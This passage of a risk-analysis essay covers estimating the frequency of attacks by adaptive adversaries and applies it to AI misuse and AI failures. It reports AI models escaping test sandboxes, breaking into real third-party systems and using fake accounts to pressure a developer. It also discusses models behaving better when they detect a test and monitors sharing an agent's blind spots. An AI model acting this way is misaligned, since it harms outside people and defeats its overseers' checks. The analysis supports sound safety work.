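Kaplan also wanted to use Bayes' theorem to estimate the probability that a plot was already under way. Suppose one group in 10,000 is planning a bombing, and such a group is a hundred times as likely as any other to buy a certain chemical. Buying it raises the probability that a group is plotting to about 1%, which might justify a closer look. But plotters who learn that the police watch for this purchase will buy something else, and then it is no longer reassuring that a group hasn't bought the chemical.

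The US Department of Homeland Security applied this kind of assessment to 28 biological agents in 2006. The assessment modeled terrorists' decisions as random events in an event tree, using probabilities supplied by experts. A National Research Council committee reviewed the work and in 2008 advised the department not to use it. The committee found mathematical errors, but it mainly objected to how the assessment treated terrorists. It wrote that the probability that an intelligent adversary chooses a course of action "should be an output of analysis, not an input". The experts' probabilities for terrorists' decisions did not depend on how much harm each attack would do, although terrorists choose attacks largely for the harm they cause.

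Some of the committee's advice would remove parts of Kaplan and Garrick's triplet. It told the department to delete the stages for how often terrorists would start an attack and for repeated attacks, because after one attack every assumption in the assessment would change. The remaining tree could help compare attacks but would no longer include their frequency. The committee also wanted single probabilities in place of distributions over probabilities, since only the averages affected the results. The averages are enough to calculate the expected harm from one attack, but an analyst would need the information in the distributions to revise the estimates later.

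Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, criticised the formula behind many of the government's other assessments. Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the chance that the attack succeeds, and consequence is the damage. Cox objected, among other things, that the formula ignores correlations between these factors. For example, a building might be unguarded one day in ten, and an attack might have a 90% chance of success on those days and a 10% chance on the others. The building's average vulnerability is 18%, but an attacker who waits for an unguarded day succeeds 90% of the time, so using the average in the formula underestimates the risk by a factor of five.

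Cox also objected that risks calculated this way can't be added together. In the cyberattack example, the bank, the hospital and the water company would lose an average of $50 million, $40 million and $30 million respectively if attacked. These figures add up to $120 million, but the group attacks only one of the three each year.

Barry Ezell and four colleagues defended the government's approach in 2010. They argued that every probability depends on what the assessor knows, so a probability for a terrorist attack is not fundamentally different from one for a storm. Ezell later added that intelligence analysts, who spend their careers studying terrorists, already consider what terrorists know. This defence has merit. An analyst who expects the group to switch to the hospital can include that in the event tree by giving one set of attack probabilities for the old defences and another for the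 new ones. Any model of terrorists' choices also needs information about their aims and resources, and much of that would come from the same analysts.

The number of probabilities required grows quickly with the number of targets. If a government can either protect or not protect each of three targets, there are eight combinations of defences, each with its own attack probabilities. With twenty targets, there are more than a million combinations. Experts can't estimate all these probabilities one by one, so they need a rule that describes how the attacker chooses.

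Brown and Cox (2011) argued in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* that an assessment can change the probabilities it is meant to measure. Suppose experts rank five attacks from most to least likely, and the attacker learns of the ranking. An attacker who expects strong defences against the top two, and thinks the bottom two are too likely to fail, will choose the middle one, which makes the ranking wrong. Another attacker, unsure what would work, might copy the attack that the government considers most likely to succeed, in which case even a random ranking would come true.

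Keeping the assessment secret doesn't solve the problem, because the attacker may find out things the defender doesn't know. Brown and Cox imagine an attacker with two plans, either of which would kill a million people if it succeeded. Plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B has a 60% chance. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, cutting the deaths from that plan to 100,000, or partly against both, cutting the deaths from either plan to 200,000. Since B looks better for the attacker, a conventional assessment would lead the defender to protect heavily against B.

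But suppose the attacker can test B in advance. There is a 60% chance that B would work, in which case the attacker uses it. Otherwise the attacker falls back on A, so there is a 12% chance of a successful attack with A.

| Defence | Deaths if B succeeds (60%) | Deaths if A succeeds (12%) | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 720,000 |
| Heavy, against B only | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 180,000 |
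| Partial, against both | 200,000 | 200,000 | 144,000 |

Partial protection against both plans is now better. If the attacker could not test B, heavy protection against B would be better, with 60,000 expected deaths instead of 120,000. The right decision depends on what the attacker can find out, which the defender may not know.

Testing plans in advance can make an attacker more of a threat, although Brown and Cox suggest that better-informed attackers can be less of one because they abandon plans that would fail. An attacker who could test both plans would make no attempt 28% of the time, but every attempt would succeed. The chance of a successful attack would therefore be 72%, compared with 60% for an attacker who could test neither.

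Past data can also mislead a defender who doesn't know who carried out each attack. Brown and Cox invented these records:

| Successful attacks | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Both groups succeed more often with type B than with type A. Type B looks harder in the bottom row only because ordinary attackers made nearly all the type B attempts, so a defender who sees only that row would strengthen defences against type A. If those defences pushed everyone to type B and each group kept its type B success rate, the overall rate would rise from 29% to 49%.

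Ezell replied that these were toy examples, with no proof that the alternatives would work on real problems. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, answered that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim, and that intelligence analysts can't take account of knowledge they don't have. They were right about the logic, but their examples show only that an assessment based on attack probabilities can recommend the wrong defence, not how often this happens. Ezell's objection still matters to an agency choosing between methods, because the agency also needs evidence that the replacement does better.

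### Modelling the attacker's choice

The repairs replace a fixed probability of attack with a model of how the attacker decides. The simplest is an attacker-defender game. The National Research Council's *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* describes a version in which the government first chooses its defences, such as 100 million doses of one of two anthrax vaccines. The attacker sees these defences and chooses the most damaging attack still possible. The government then limits the damage with whatever it has in stock. The analyst finds the attacker's best response to each set of defences, then chooses the defences for which that response does the least damage. For the bank, hospital and water company, this means spreading the money among them.

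This model assumes that the attacker wants to maximise exactly what the defender wants to minimise, and that the attacker can see the defences and work out the best response. The committee thought large investments would necessarily be visible, and cited a captured al-Qaeda manual as evidence that the group wanted to do as much damage as possible. If attackers have other goals or make mistakes, they will do less damage than the model predicts, so its result is an upper limit. That limit holds only for attacks on the list, and only if the analyst's figures for success and damage are right.

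An upper limit of this kind can remain valid after it is published. Once the three chances are equal, the group can read the whole assessment and still do no better than an expected $27 million per attack. The limit holds even though the analyst can't predict which target the group will choose.

Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, object that defenders who rely on game theory often overspend because they prepare for an opponent more ruthless and calculating than the one they face. Standard games also assume that each side knows what the other believes and wants, which is unrealistic when both are hiding it.

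Adversarial risk analysis, which David Rios Insua, Jesus Rios and David Banks proposed in 2009, drops that assumption. The analyst takes the defender's side and puts probabilities on everything unknown about the attacker, including what the attacker wants, believes and can do. A computer then draws thousands of possible attackers from these distributions and works out what each would choose. This makes the attack probability an output, as the National Research Council wanted. If half of the simulated attackers choose the hospital, the probability of an attack on it is 50%.

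Suppose the defender thinks there is a 50% chance that the group knows about the bank's new security and will attack the hospital. There is a 30% chance that it hasn't noticed and will still attack the bank, and a 20% chance that it has a grudge against the water company and will attack it regardless. In millions of dollars, the expected loss with all the new security at the bank is:

100 × (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 29

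This is slightly worse than the $27 million loss from spreading the money. But if there were a 40% chance that the group hasn't noticed and a 40% chance that it knows, the loss would be $26 million, and protecting only the bank would be slightly better. The decision depends on a difference of ten percentage points in the defender's belief about what criminals have noticed, and few defenders could justify such a precise estimate.

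The defender may also be unsure how the opponent reasons, which Banks and colleagues call concept uncertainty. They classify attackers by level of reasoning. A level-0 attacker follows habit and keeps attacking the bank. A level-1 attacker assumes that the defender follows habit and chooses the best attack against those habitual defences. A level-2 attacker expects the defender to plan against a habitual attacker, and so to protect the bank heavily. Experiments suggest that people rarely go beyond level 2 except in highly structured games such as chess. This limit makes the analysis manageable for human attackers, but it may not apply to attackers who plan with AI.

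Researchers have applied the method to piracy, counterterrorism and cybersecurity, according to *Insider threat modeling* (2019). For a single decision, it is more flexible than a game-theoretic model, but each extra level of reasoning requires more probabilities that nobody can check. Banks and colleagues say the probability of each action by the opponent is the hardest input to obtain, and the method replaces it with several inputs that are also hard to obtain.

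In an agent-based simulation, the analyst writes a rule for each attacker and defender and lets them interact over time. Suppose 100 groups start with the original shares of attacks, just after the bank has improved its security. Each month, half of the groups that are not attacking the hospital notice that it is now the easiest target and switch to it:

| Months after the change | Groups attacking the bank | Hospital | Water company | Expected loss per attack |
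|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 30 | 10 | $21 million |
| 1 | 30 | 65 | 5 | $31 million |
| 2 | 15 | 82.5 | 2.5 | $35 million |
| 3 | 7.5 | 91.25 | 1.25 | $38 million |

These figures are averages. A real simulation would include chance and count groups in whole numbers. It can also let the hospital respond by improving its security, which would send the groups elsewhere. The simulation doesn't have to assume that either side is especially clever or knows everything. But the analyst has to invent the rules each side follows, and the results depend heavily on them. If only a tenth of the remaining groups switched each month, the loss after three months would be $26 million instead of $38 million.

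The National Research Council suggested testing such assumptions with red teams, people who play the attackers and try to win. This is a fairly cheap way to find options that the analyst missed, but it can't show by itself which defence is the best use of the money.

### How long an estimate of AI misuse lasts

Attackers who use AI can adapt by changing their tools as well as their targets. If one company's model refuses to help with an attack, a group can try another company's model, or one it can download and run without safeguards. Reducing misuse of a single model may therefore reduce total harm by much less than it would seem from the company's own figures. To estimate what a safeguard achieves, an analyst has to account for what attackers could do with the next-best model available to them.

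Some parts of a misuse scenario are more stable than others:

| Part of the scenario | What changes it | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| Physical effects, such as how a known pathogen spreads | Vaccines, spare equipment, recovery plans | Usually years |
| Attackers' aims | Politics, money, ideology | Often years |
| Number of capable attackers | Access to AI, arrests | Months to years |
| Chance that an attack succeeds | New AI models, new defences | Weeks to months |
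| Target, route and AI model chosen | What attackers learn about defences | Days to months |

The speeds are rough judgements with some exceptions, such as an attacker who modifies a pathogen and may change how it spreads. But going by the table, analysts can probably reuse much of their work on consequences while they revise the frequencies. The table is also a reason to favour defences that limit the damage wherever an attack lands, which Brown and Cox call resilience. If backups cut the damage from any successful attack by 40%, the expected loss in the cyberattack example falls by 40% whichever target the group chooses.

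A narrow scenario goes out of date faster than a broad one. If companies fix the software flaws that SaferAI's ransomware scenario depends on, the same groups may switch to phishing. The scenario would then become less frequent, but the total number of ransomware attacks might hardly change. An analyst who tracked only that scenario would conclude that the risk from ransomware had fallen.

Such responses are hard to represent in the diagrams analysts use. An event tree runs only forward. A Bayesian network, in which arrows show how some quantities affect the probabilities of others, can't normally contain a loop, as *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* points out. Attacks and defences affect each other, so an analyst who wants to model both effects has to extend the network, for instance with a separate copy for each month.

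How quickly a fixed estimate becomes outdated depends mainly on how fast attackers switch. In the simulation, the $21 million estimate is about a third too low after one month. If only a tenth of the remaining groups switched each month, the estimate would take between six and seven months to become that inaccurate. The government's bioterrorism assessments were due every two years. After two years, the loss would be close to $40 million at the faster rate and about $38 million at the slower one.

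New AI models can make an estimate out of date even if attackers keep the same targets. The chance that an attack succeeds may not rise as fast as AI's hacking ability, but an estimate based on last year's models could easily be wrong by now. A major model release, a new safeguard or a first successful attack is therefore a reason to redo the estimate, even if the next review isn't due yet.

A run of accurate forecasts is a poor reason to wait. Brown and Cox quote an evaluation of a US military system for predicting political crises. It found that simple models could come close to the 80% accuracy target largely by assuming that current conflicts would continue and peaceful countries would stay peaceful. Such a model misses every start and end of a conflict. A forecast that next year's AI misuse will resemble this year's could look just as accurate until attackers gained a new ability.

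For a similar reason, quiet years are weak evidence that the risk is low. Brown and Cox describe a patient attacker who waits until the chance of success passes some level. If a group will attempt a biological attack only when AI gives it at least a 50% chance of success, it won't attack while that chance rises from 10% to 40%. An analyst who treated the attack as a random event would lower their estimate of its frequency with every quiet year, even as the group came closer to acting.

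## What if the AI system itself looks for unlisted failures?

An AI system can get around defences with no human attacker involved. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that the models then got into the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. An analyst could have listed "a model escapes through an unknown flaw" as a scenario, but could not have included the specific flaw in a fault tree.

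### Unforeseen methods and conflicting aims

A capable system may cause harm just by finding an unforeseen way to do its task. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a test in which Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and the model ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally released models. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's scope and affected real people and organisations. It used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

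A system might instead have aims that conflict with its operators' aims, such as staying in service when they want to replace it. Suppose there are 20 ways to complete a task, and one of them does serious harm. A system that picks at random does harm 5% of the time. If engineers block the harmful way, it picks from the other 19 and no longer does serious harm. If the harm served the system's aims, the system would choose the harmful way every time, and would look for another harmful way after engineers blocked the first. It would also have a reason to behave well whenever people were checking.

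The two systems differ less when a task is badly designed. If none of the 19 harmless ways works, the system with no aims of its own can finish the task only by doing harm.

Neither system needs a malicious person to direct it, and both are a problem for an analyst who has to list failures in advance. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that AI systems can "actively generate novel failure paths" that are missing from event diagrams. They compare the analyst's job to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

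### What search does to a frequency

Suppose there are 1,000 independent routes to some failure, and each has a 0.1% chance of being open, perhaps because of a software flaw or a password left in a file. An AI system that happens to take one route during a task has a 0.1% chance of finding it open. A system that tries every route has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of finding at least one open.

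| Routes tried | Chance of finding an opening |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 500 | 39% |
| 1,000 | 63% |

An open route stays open until someone closes it, so the 63% mostly reflects uncertainty about whether a particular system has an open route. The figure also depends on the routes being independent. If a single flaw opened all of them together, the probability would be only 0.1%.

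Now suppose engineers have listed 900 of the 1,000 routes, and they block all 900. The table assumes that a searching system tries the listed routes first and stops when it gets through:

| | Fails by a listed route | Fails by an unlisted route | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random route, before blocking | 0.09% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| One random route, after blocking | 0 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Full search, before blocking | 59% | 4% | 63% |
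| Full search, after blocking | 0 | 10% | 10% |

Blocking the listed routes is clearly worthwhile, since it cuts the total from 63% to 10%. But the frequency of the residual category rises from 4% to 10%, even though the unlisted routes have not changed. Before the blocking, the system usually got through by a listed route before trying an unlisted one. An analyst who used that earlier record to estimate the residual category's frequency after the blocking would get too low a figure.

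The benefit can also be much smaller. A system that can try only 100 routes has a 10% chance of success before the fix. If it tries only the 100 unlisted routes after the fix, its chance is still 10%. If it can't tell which routes are blocked and picks 100 at random, only about ten will be unlisted, and its chance falls to 1%.

All these figures are calculated for 100 unlisted routes, but no analyst would know the actual number. With 1,000 routes, a full search would still succeed 63% of the time after the fix.

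### Safeguards that fail together

Developers usually rely on several safeguards, so that a system that gets past one will meet another. If three safeguards each fail 1% of the time and the failures are independent, all three fail together one time in a million. But suppose a tenth of each safeguard's failures are common-cause failures that defeat all three. The shared cause alone occurs 0.1% of the time, so the probability that all three fail is:

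0.001 + 0.009³ ≈ 0.001

That is one in a thousand, a thousand times the figure for independent safeguards. Adding more safeguards of the same kind hardly helps:

| Safeguards | All fail, if independent | All fail, if a tenth of failures are shared | All fail, if a hundredth are shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 925 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 3 | 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 9,900 |
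| 4 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

A developer with three safeguards would gain almost nothing from adding a fourth, but reducing the shared failures from a tenth to a hundredth would cut the risk by a factor of ten.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a real case of barriers weakened for a shared reason. Claude models broke into real third-party systems on four occasions, all during cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. The models also ran without their usual cyber safeguards, as is standard in such tests.

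Little protection remained once the test's isolation failed. An analyst might have counted the safeguards and the model's tendency not to attack real targets as two further barriers, but the safeguards were off because this was a test, and the instructions gave the model a reason to treat every target as simulated.

Safeguards built on similar AI models may share failures for other reasons. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers now commonly use a language model to monitor an AI agent. If the monitor and the agent come from the same base model or learned from much the same data, they may both fail to recognise the same harmful action. Buying the monitor from another company may help less than expected, because companies train their models on much of the same public text. The monitor and the agent probably share fewer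 failures when the monitor has different evidence, such as network records instead of the agent's own account. A simple rule that blocks every outside connection can't fail by misinterpreting a request, although someone can still configure it wrongly.

Anthropic's search for further incidents shows that AI models can help find failures in similar models, and that a different kind of check is also valuable. Its first scan, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a set of tests that had internet access. Staff found that set while gathering transcripts to share with METR, an outside research group, and discovered the fourth incident in it. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that an initial filter had flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. That result is reassuring, but an equally large review by something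 other than Claude would be more so.

Developers can measure some of this overlap. Suppose two safeguards each miss 100 of the same 10,000 dangerous test cases. They should miss about one case in common if their failures are independent, and about 11 if a tenth of their failures are shared.

Safeguards that rarely fail together may still not stop an AI system that searches for cases they all miss. Suppose one case in a million gets past all three safeguards, and does so every time. A system that tries a million different cases then has a 63% chance of finding one. If a tenth of the failures are shared, it needs to try only a thousand cases for the same chance.

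### Whether test results carry over to use

An analyst who uses a test result as a frequency has to assume that the situations in the tests are similar to those in actual use, and that the system behaves similarly in both.

How often these failures occur depends heavily on the situation. AISI saw unsanctioned actions in 21% of its runs with Mythos 5, while Anthropic found four serious incidents in 481 million transcripts, or about one in 120 million. The figures cover different models and different kinds of incident, but much of the gap must come from the conditions. AISI gave an agent a hacking task and a way to reach real systems, while the initial filter flagged only about 2% of Anthropic's transcripts for a closer look. Neither figure is the frequency an ordinary customer should expect.

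Behaviour is harder to check because current models often detect that they are being tested. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 and rated its misalignment risk as low. Anthropic's tests included a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed environment the model was supposed to stay inside. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5, another recent model, and 39% for Mythos 5. But its outputs also expressed suspicion of being tested more often than those of other recent Claude models, which Anthropic says makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

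Better training or better recognition of tests could explain the fall from 39% to 3.1%. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI had already disagreed in October about which of these explained the improvement in models newer than Mythos 5.

If Mythos 5.2 were really as likely as Mythos 5 to leave the sandbox, awareness of being tested would have to stop it in 92% of the scenarios where it would otherwise leave. Anthropic also examined the model's internal workings during a separate set of audits. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the results link awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. If awareness prevented every escape in 43% of the sandbox scenarios and none in the rest, the rate without awareness would be 3.1% ÷ 0.57, or 5.4%, and most of the improvement over Mythos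 5 would be real.

But the 43% comes from different tests and may be too low for the sandbox. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), AISI reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Considering the possibility is much weaker than acting on it, but if the model acted on it nearly that often, awareness of being tested could account for the whole improvement.

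An experiment can measure the effect by changing only the signs that the model is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave a task with a forbidden shortcut to Claude Fable 5.2, the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 but with stricter safeguards. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line lowered the rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 only from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on one artificial environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. But a developer who ran only the labelled version would have underestimated the unlabelled rate by a factor of about five. The gap between tests and real use could be even larger if the model sometimes suspected a test without the label.

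Awareness of a test can also make behaviour worse. A model that treats its targets as simulated may attack systems it would otherwise leave alone, which could help explain the four incidents at Anthropic's testing partner. So an analyst can't assume that the real rate is higher than the test rate. cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic doesn't report the direction or size of the effect for Mythos 5.2, and without them nobody can correct the 3.1%.

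### How far limits and testing help

An AI system can use only the routes that its access and abilities allow, so limiting its access can block routes that nobody has listed. Cutting off the internet, for example, closes every route that needs it. Rasmussen's team had a similar constraint, because a reactor accident could release large amounts of radioactivity only if fuel melted. If all 1,000 routes in the earlier example needed the internet and the isolation failed 1% of the time, the chance that a full search succeeded would be 0.01 × 63%, or about 0.6%.

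The analyst then needs a good estimate for one barrier instead of a complete list of routes. But that estimate has to hold against a system that searches for gaps in the barrier, and OpenAI's models found such a gap. Isolation also makes a system less useful and a test less realistic. AISI had allowed internet access to match the tools a real attacker would have. After the incident, it paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the tighter access controls and real-time monitoring it introduced before resuming most of its testing. Those changes make an accident less likely, but tests with less access may reveal less about what a system with full access would do.

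Developers can also search for openings before a system is in use. If they try half of the 1,000 routes and close any openings they find, a later full search by the system finds an opening 39% of the time instead of 63%. They do better if they search with the same AI model, because it is likely to find the same openings both times. A shared blind spot is harmless here, because the system also misses the openings that the developers missed.

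This advantage lasts until a stronger model arrives. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, told Anthropic that each round of work with Claude models had left fewer and subtler bugs in Firefox. Yet Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's results at finding vulnerabilities. An unnamed security firm found that every other leading model it tested had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found.

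The most basic reply is that a system without conflicting aims need not act as an opponent. It may finish a task in an unexpected way, but it has no reason to keep looking for ways to do harm. If developers could establish that their systems have no conflicting aims, the 63% would apply to very few systems.

They would have to be very sure of it, because Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg's formula for flawed analyses applies here too. Suppose a developer is 99% confident that a system has no conflicting aims and would try only one route, at random, and gives a 1% probability to its searching all 1,000. The overall chance of failure is then:

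0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 63% ≈ 0.7%

Almost nine-tenths of this comes from the unlikely case.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is "very unlikely" in its models, and that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment exists. It gives these verbal likelihoods instead of frequencies. One of its premises is that "threat modeling is sufficient", meaning that the set of scenarios is complete enough. It acknowledges, among other limitations, that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes and that their abilities or tendencies may change suddenly with scale. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low because the cybersecurity incidents made it less certain. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz tentatively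 agrees with the low rating for Mythos 5.2, but calls such assessments "a function of vibes".

### What would make a frequency meaningful again

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* argues that engineers can specify and bound the ways a nuclear plant or aircraft fails, and that this condition does not hold for the most advanced AI. An analyst can still estimate a frequency for a particular AI system under stated conditions, if five assumptions hold:

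| Assumption | How a developer could support it |
|---|---|
| The model, its tools and its access stay the same | Redo the estimate after any change |
| Test situations resemble those in use | Base the tests on records of real tasks |
| Awareness of a test has no effect, or an effect of known size | Vary the signs of a test and measure the difference |
| Search can reach only a limited set of routes | Find a barrier that every harmful route must cross, and have strong models try to break it |
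| The rate of joint safeguard failures is known | Run all the safeguards on the same cases |

For a minor failure, such as an agent taking a forbidden shortcut in a coding task, a developer can check the assumptions against the outcome. If the predicted rate from testing is three shortcuts per 10,000 tasks, then a million monitored tasks should contain about 300. Finding 3,000 would show that at least one assumption was wrong, or that the monitoring measured something different.

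Nobody can check a predicted frequency of catastrophe this way. A developer could test the barrier in the fourth row thousands of times without a failure, but that result would apply only to the models that had tried to break it. The next model might try a route that the others hadn't found.

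## What can an incomplete scenario set be used for?

An analyst can use an incomplete list of scenarios to support decisions that need only one credible scenario, but not decisions that need a bound on the total risk.

### From weak points to safety limits

One scenario is enough to reveal a weak point. If a planted document can make an AI assistant leak data, the developer should fix the problem even if the set is missing many other scenarios. The developer also doesn't need to know how often such leaks would happen, so a method such as STPA, which doesn't estimate frequencies, is good enough for this purpose.

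Ranking safeguards requires a fuller list. Suppose a developer can afford only one of two safeguards. A filter on biology questions would halve the frequency of attacks with a pathogen. A monitor that watches everything the system does would cut every kind of catastrophe by 20%, including kinds nobody has listed. The frequencies here are invented:

| Catastrophes per year | No new safeguard | Biology filter | General monitor |
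|---|---|---|---|
| Attack with a pathogen | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.0016 |
| Attack on the power grid | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0008 |
| Escape from containment | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0008 |
| **Listed total** | **0.004** | **0.003** | **0.0032** |
| Unlisted catastrophes | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.0016 |
| **Full total** | **0.006** | **0.005** | **0.0048** |

The filter is better if we count only the listed scenarios, but the monitor is better if unlisted catastrophes happen more than once in a thousand years, as they do in this example. An incomplete list therefore favours safeguards aimed at the scenarios on it. When two safeguards look about equally good, this is a reason to prefer the more general one, although we can only guess its effect on unlisted scenarios.

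An incomplete scenario set can be used to compare two AI models if the missing risks are about the same size for both. That assumption is reasonable for two versions of a model with similar abilities and the same access. It is much less reasonable when the newer model can do things the older one couldn't, because those new abilities are likely to create scenarios that nobody has listed. The comparison will then tend to understate the newer model's risk relative to the older one's.

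An analyst can also use the listed scenarios to set a minimum for the total risk. If the scenarios don't overlap, the true frequency of all catastrophes is at least the sum of the listed scenarios' true frequencies. But the analyst has only estimates of those frequencies, which can be too high. In the example, the estimates add up to 0.004 a year. Suppose the true frequency of the pathogen scenario is 0.0002 instead of 0.002, the other estimates are correct, and unlisted catastrophes have a frequency of 0.001. The true total is then 0.0032, which is below the estimated minimum of 0.004.

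Cautious assumptions can make frequency estimates too high. SaferAI's totals are calculated as if defenders don't respond, so they aren't necessarily minimums. A safer way to get a minimum is to add up a low estimate of each scenario's frequency. If an analyst is 95% confident in each of three low estimates, they can be at least 85% confident that all three frequencies are at least that high, and so that the total is at least the sum of the low estimates.

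A sound minimum for the total frequency of catastrophes can be enough to reject a system. If a government tolerates one catastrophe in a thousand years and the minimum is one in 500 years, it can reject the system without knowing about unlisted scenarios. Adding more scenarios, for instance through years of dark speculation, can raise the minimum but can't show that the total is below the limit.

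To show that the total frequency of catastrophes is below the government's limit, an analyst needs an upper bound for the listed scenarios and another for everything else. Game-theoretic methods can help with the first bound, but they cover only listed attacks. For the second, four years without a catastrophe give an upper bound of 0.75 catastrophes a year, which is 750 times the limit.

An assessor also has to decide how cautious to be. Gasiola and colleagues point out that an assessor can use the top of the plausible range for a harm's probability, which deliberately overestimates the risk, or the bottom, which avoids unnecessary regulation. For a safety limit, the assessor must use the top of the range.

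### Agreement between imperfect models

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* grew out of a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. Their discussion suggested that many current methods give only lower bounds on risk, because they cover a fraction of the possible scenarios. Such estimates can help identify the main routes to harm and compare safeguards, but they are less suited to setting limits or showing that a system is safe. Even in cybersecurity, there is no objective test of whether a scenario set is sufficient.

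The participants also expected the field to need several risk models, partly because decision makers ask different questions. An analyst judging whether a system has crossed a limit needs a model that is clear about risks near that limit, while an analyst choosing a safeguard needs one that traces how each step of an attack leads to the next. Disagreement between models can also show analysts which assumptions affect the answer most.

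Models that produce different estimates of total damage may still produce the same ranking of safeguards. Suppose one model estimates $100 million of damage a year and another estimates $3 billion, but in both, safeguard A prevents more damage than B, and B more than C. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* suggests that a shared ranking like this may matter more to a decision maker than an accurate total.

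If two models both rank safeguard A first, that is enough for someone who has already decided to buy one safeguard and only has to choose which. But suppose A costs $100 million a year and would prevent $40 million of damage under the first model and $900 million under the second. A is still the best safeguard under both models, but it is worth buying only under the second.

Agreement between models is also weak evidence if they use the same list of scenarios. Ten models built on the three scenarios in the earlier example could all rank the biology filter first and all be wrong because they leave out the same scenarios.

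The paper cites weather forecasting as a precedent for combining models. Forecasters give more weight to models that have predicted better, which they can do because they learn each day whether yesterday's forecast was right. Nobody has a record like that for AI catastrophes, so the weights would depend on someone's opinion of each model.

### What the rules require

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU's AI law. Its *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces online, covers "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale risks from the most advanced models. Its drafters assumed that it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. A company that signs it commits to several steps for each risk:

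| Step | What the company must do | What the code leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | Develop "appropriate" scenarios | How many, and in how much detail |
| Modelling | Build on the scenarios with at least "state-of-the-art" methods | Which methods qualify |
| Estimation | Estimate the probability and severity of harm | Whether to use numbers or words |
| Acceptance | Judge the risk against set criteria, with a safety margin | Where the limits lie and how large the margin is |

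These steps match the parts of Kaplan and Garrick's triplet, but a company can complete them without giving any frequencies. The code gives "probability: unlikely" combined with "impact: high" as an example of an estimate. The acceptance criteria are usually tiers based on what a model can do, and companies can choose to add risk estimates. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* reports that there is no consensus on what counts as state of the art.

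Yet the code requires the most demanding use of a scenario set. A company may go ahead with a model only if it finds the *overall* systemic risk acceptable, as well as each risk on its list. The safety margin must take into account uncertainty, including how accurate similar assessments have been, and could in principle cover unlisted scenarios. The code also requires open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, which may reveal some unlisted scenarios that the company can then add.

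California's law defines a catastrophic risk by its size and cause. In AGORA's copy of *California SB 53* (2025), it is a "foreseeable and material risk" that an advanced model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
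- carried out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escaped the control of its developer or user

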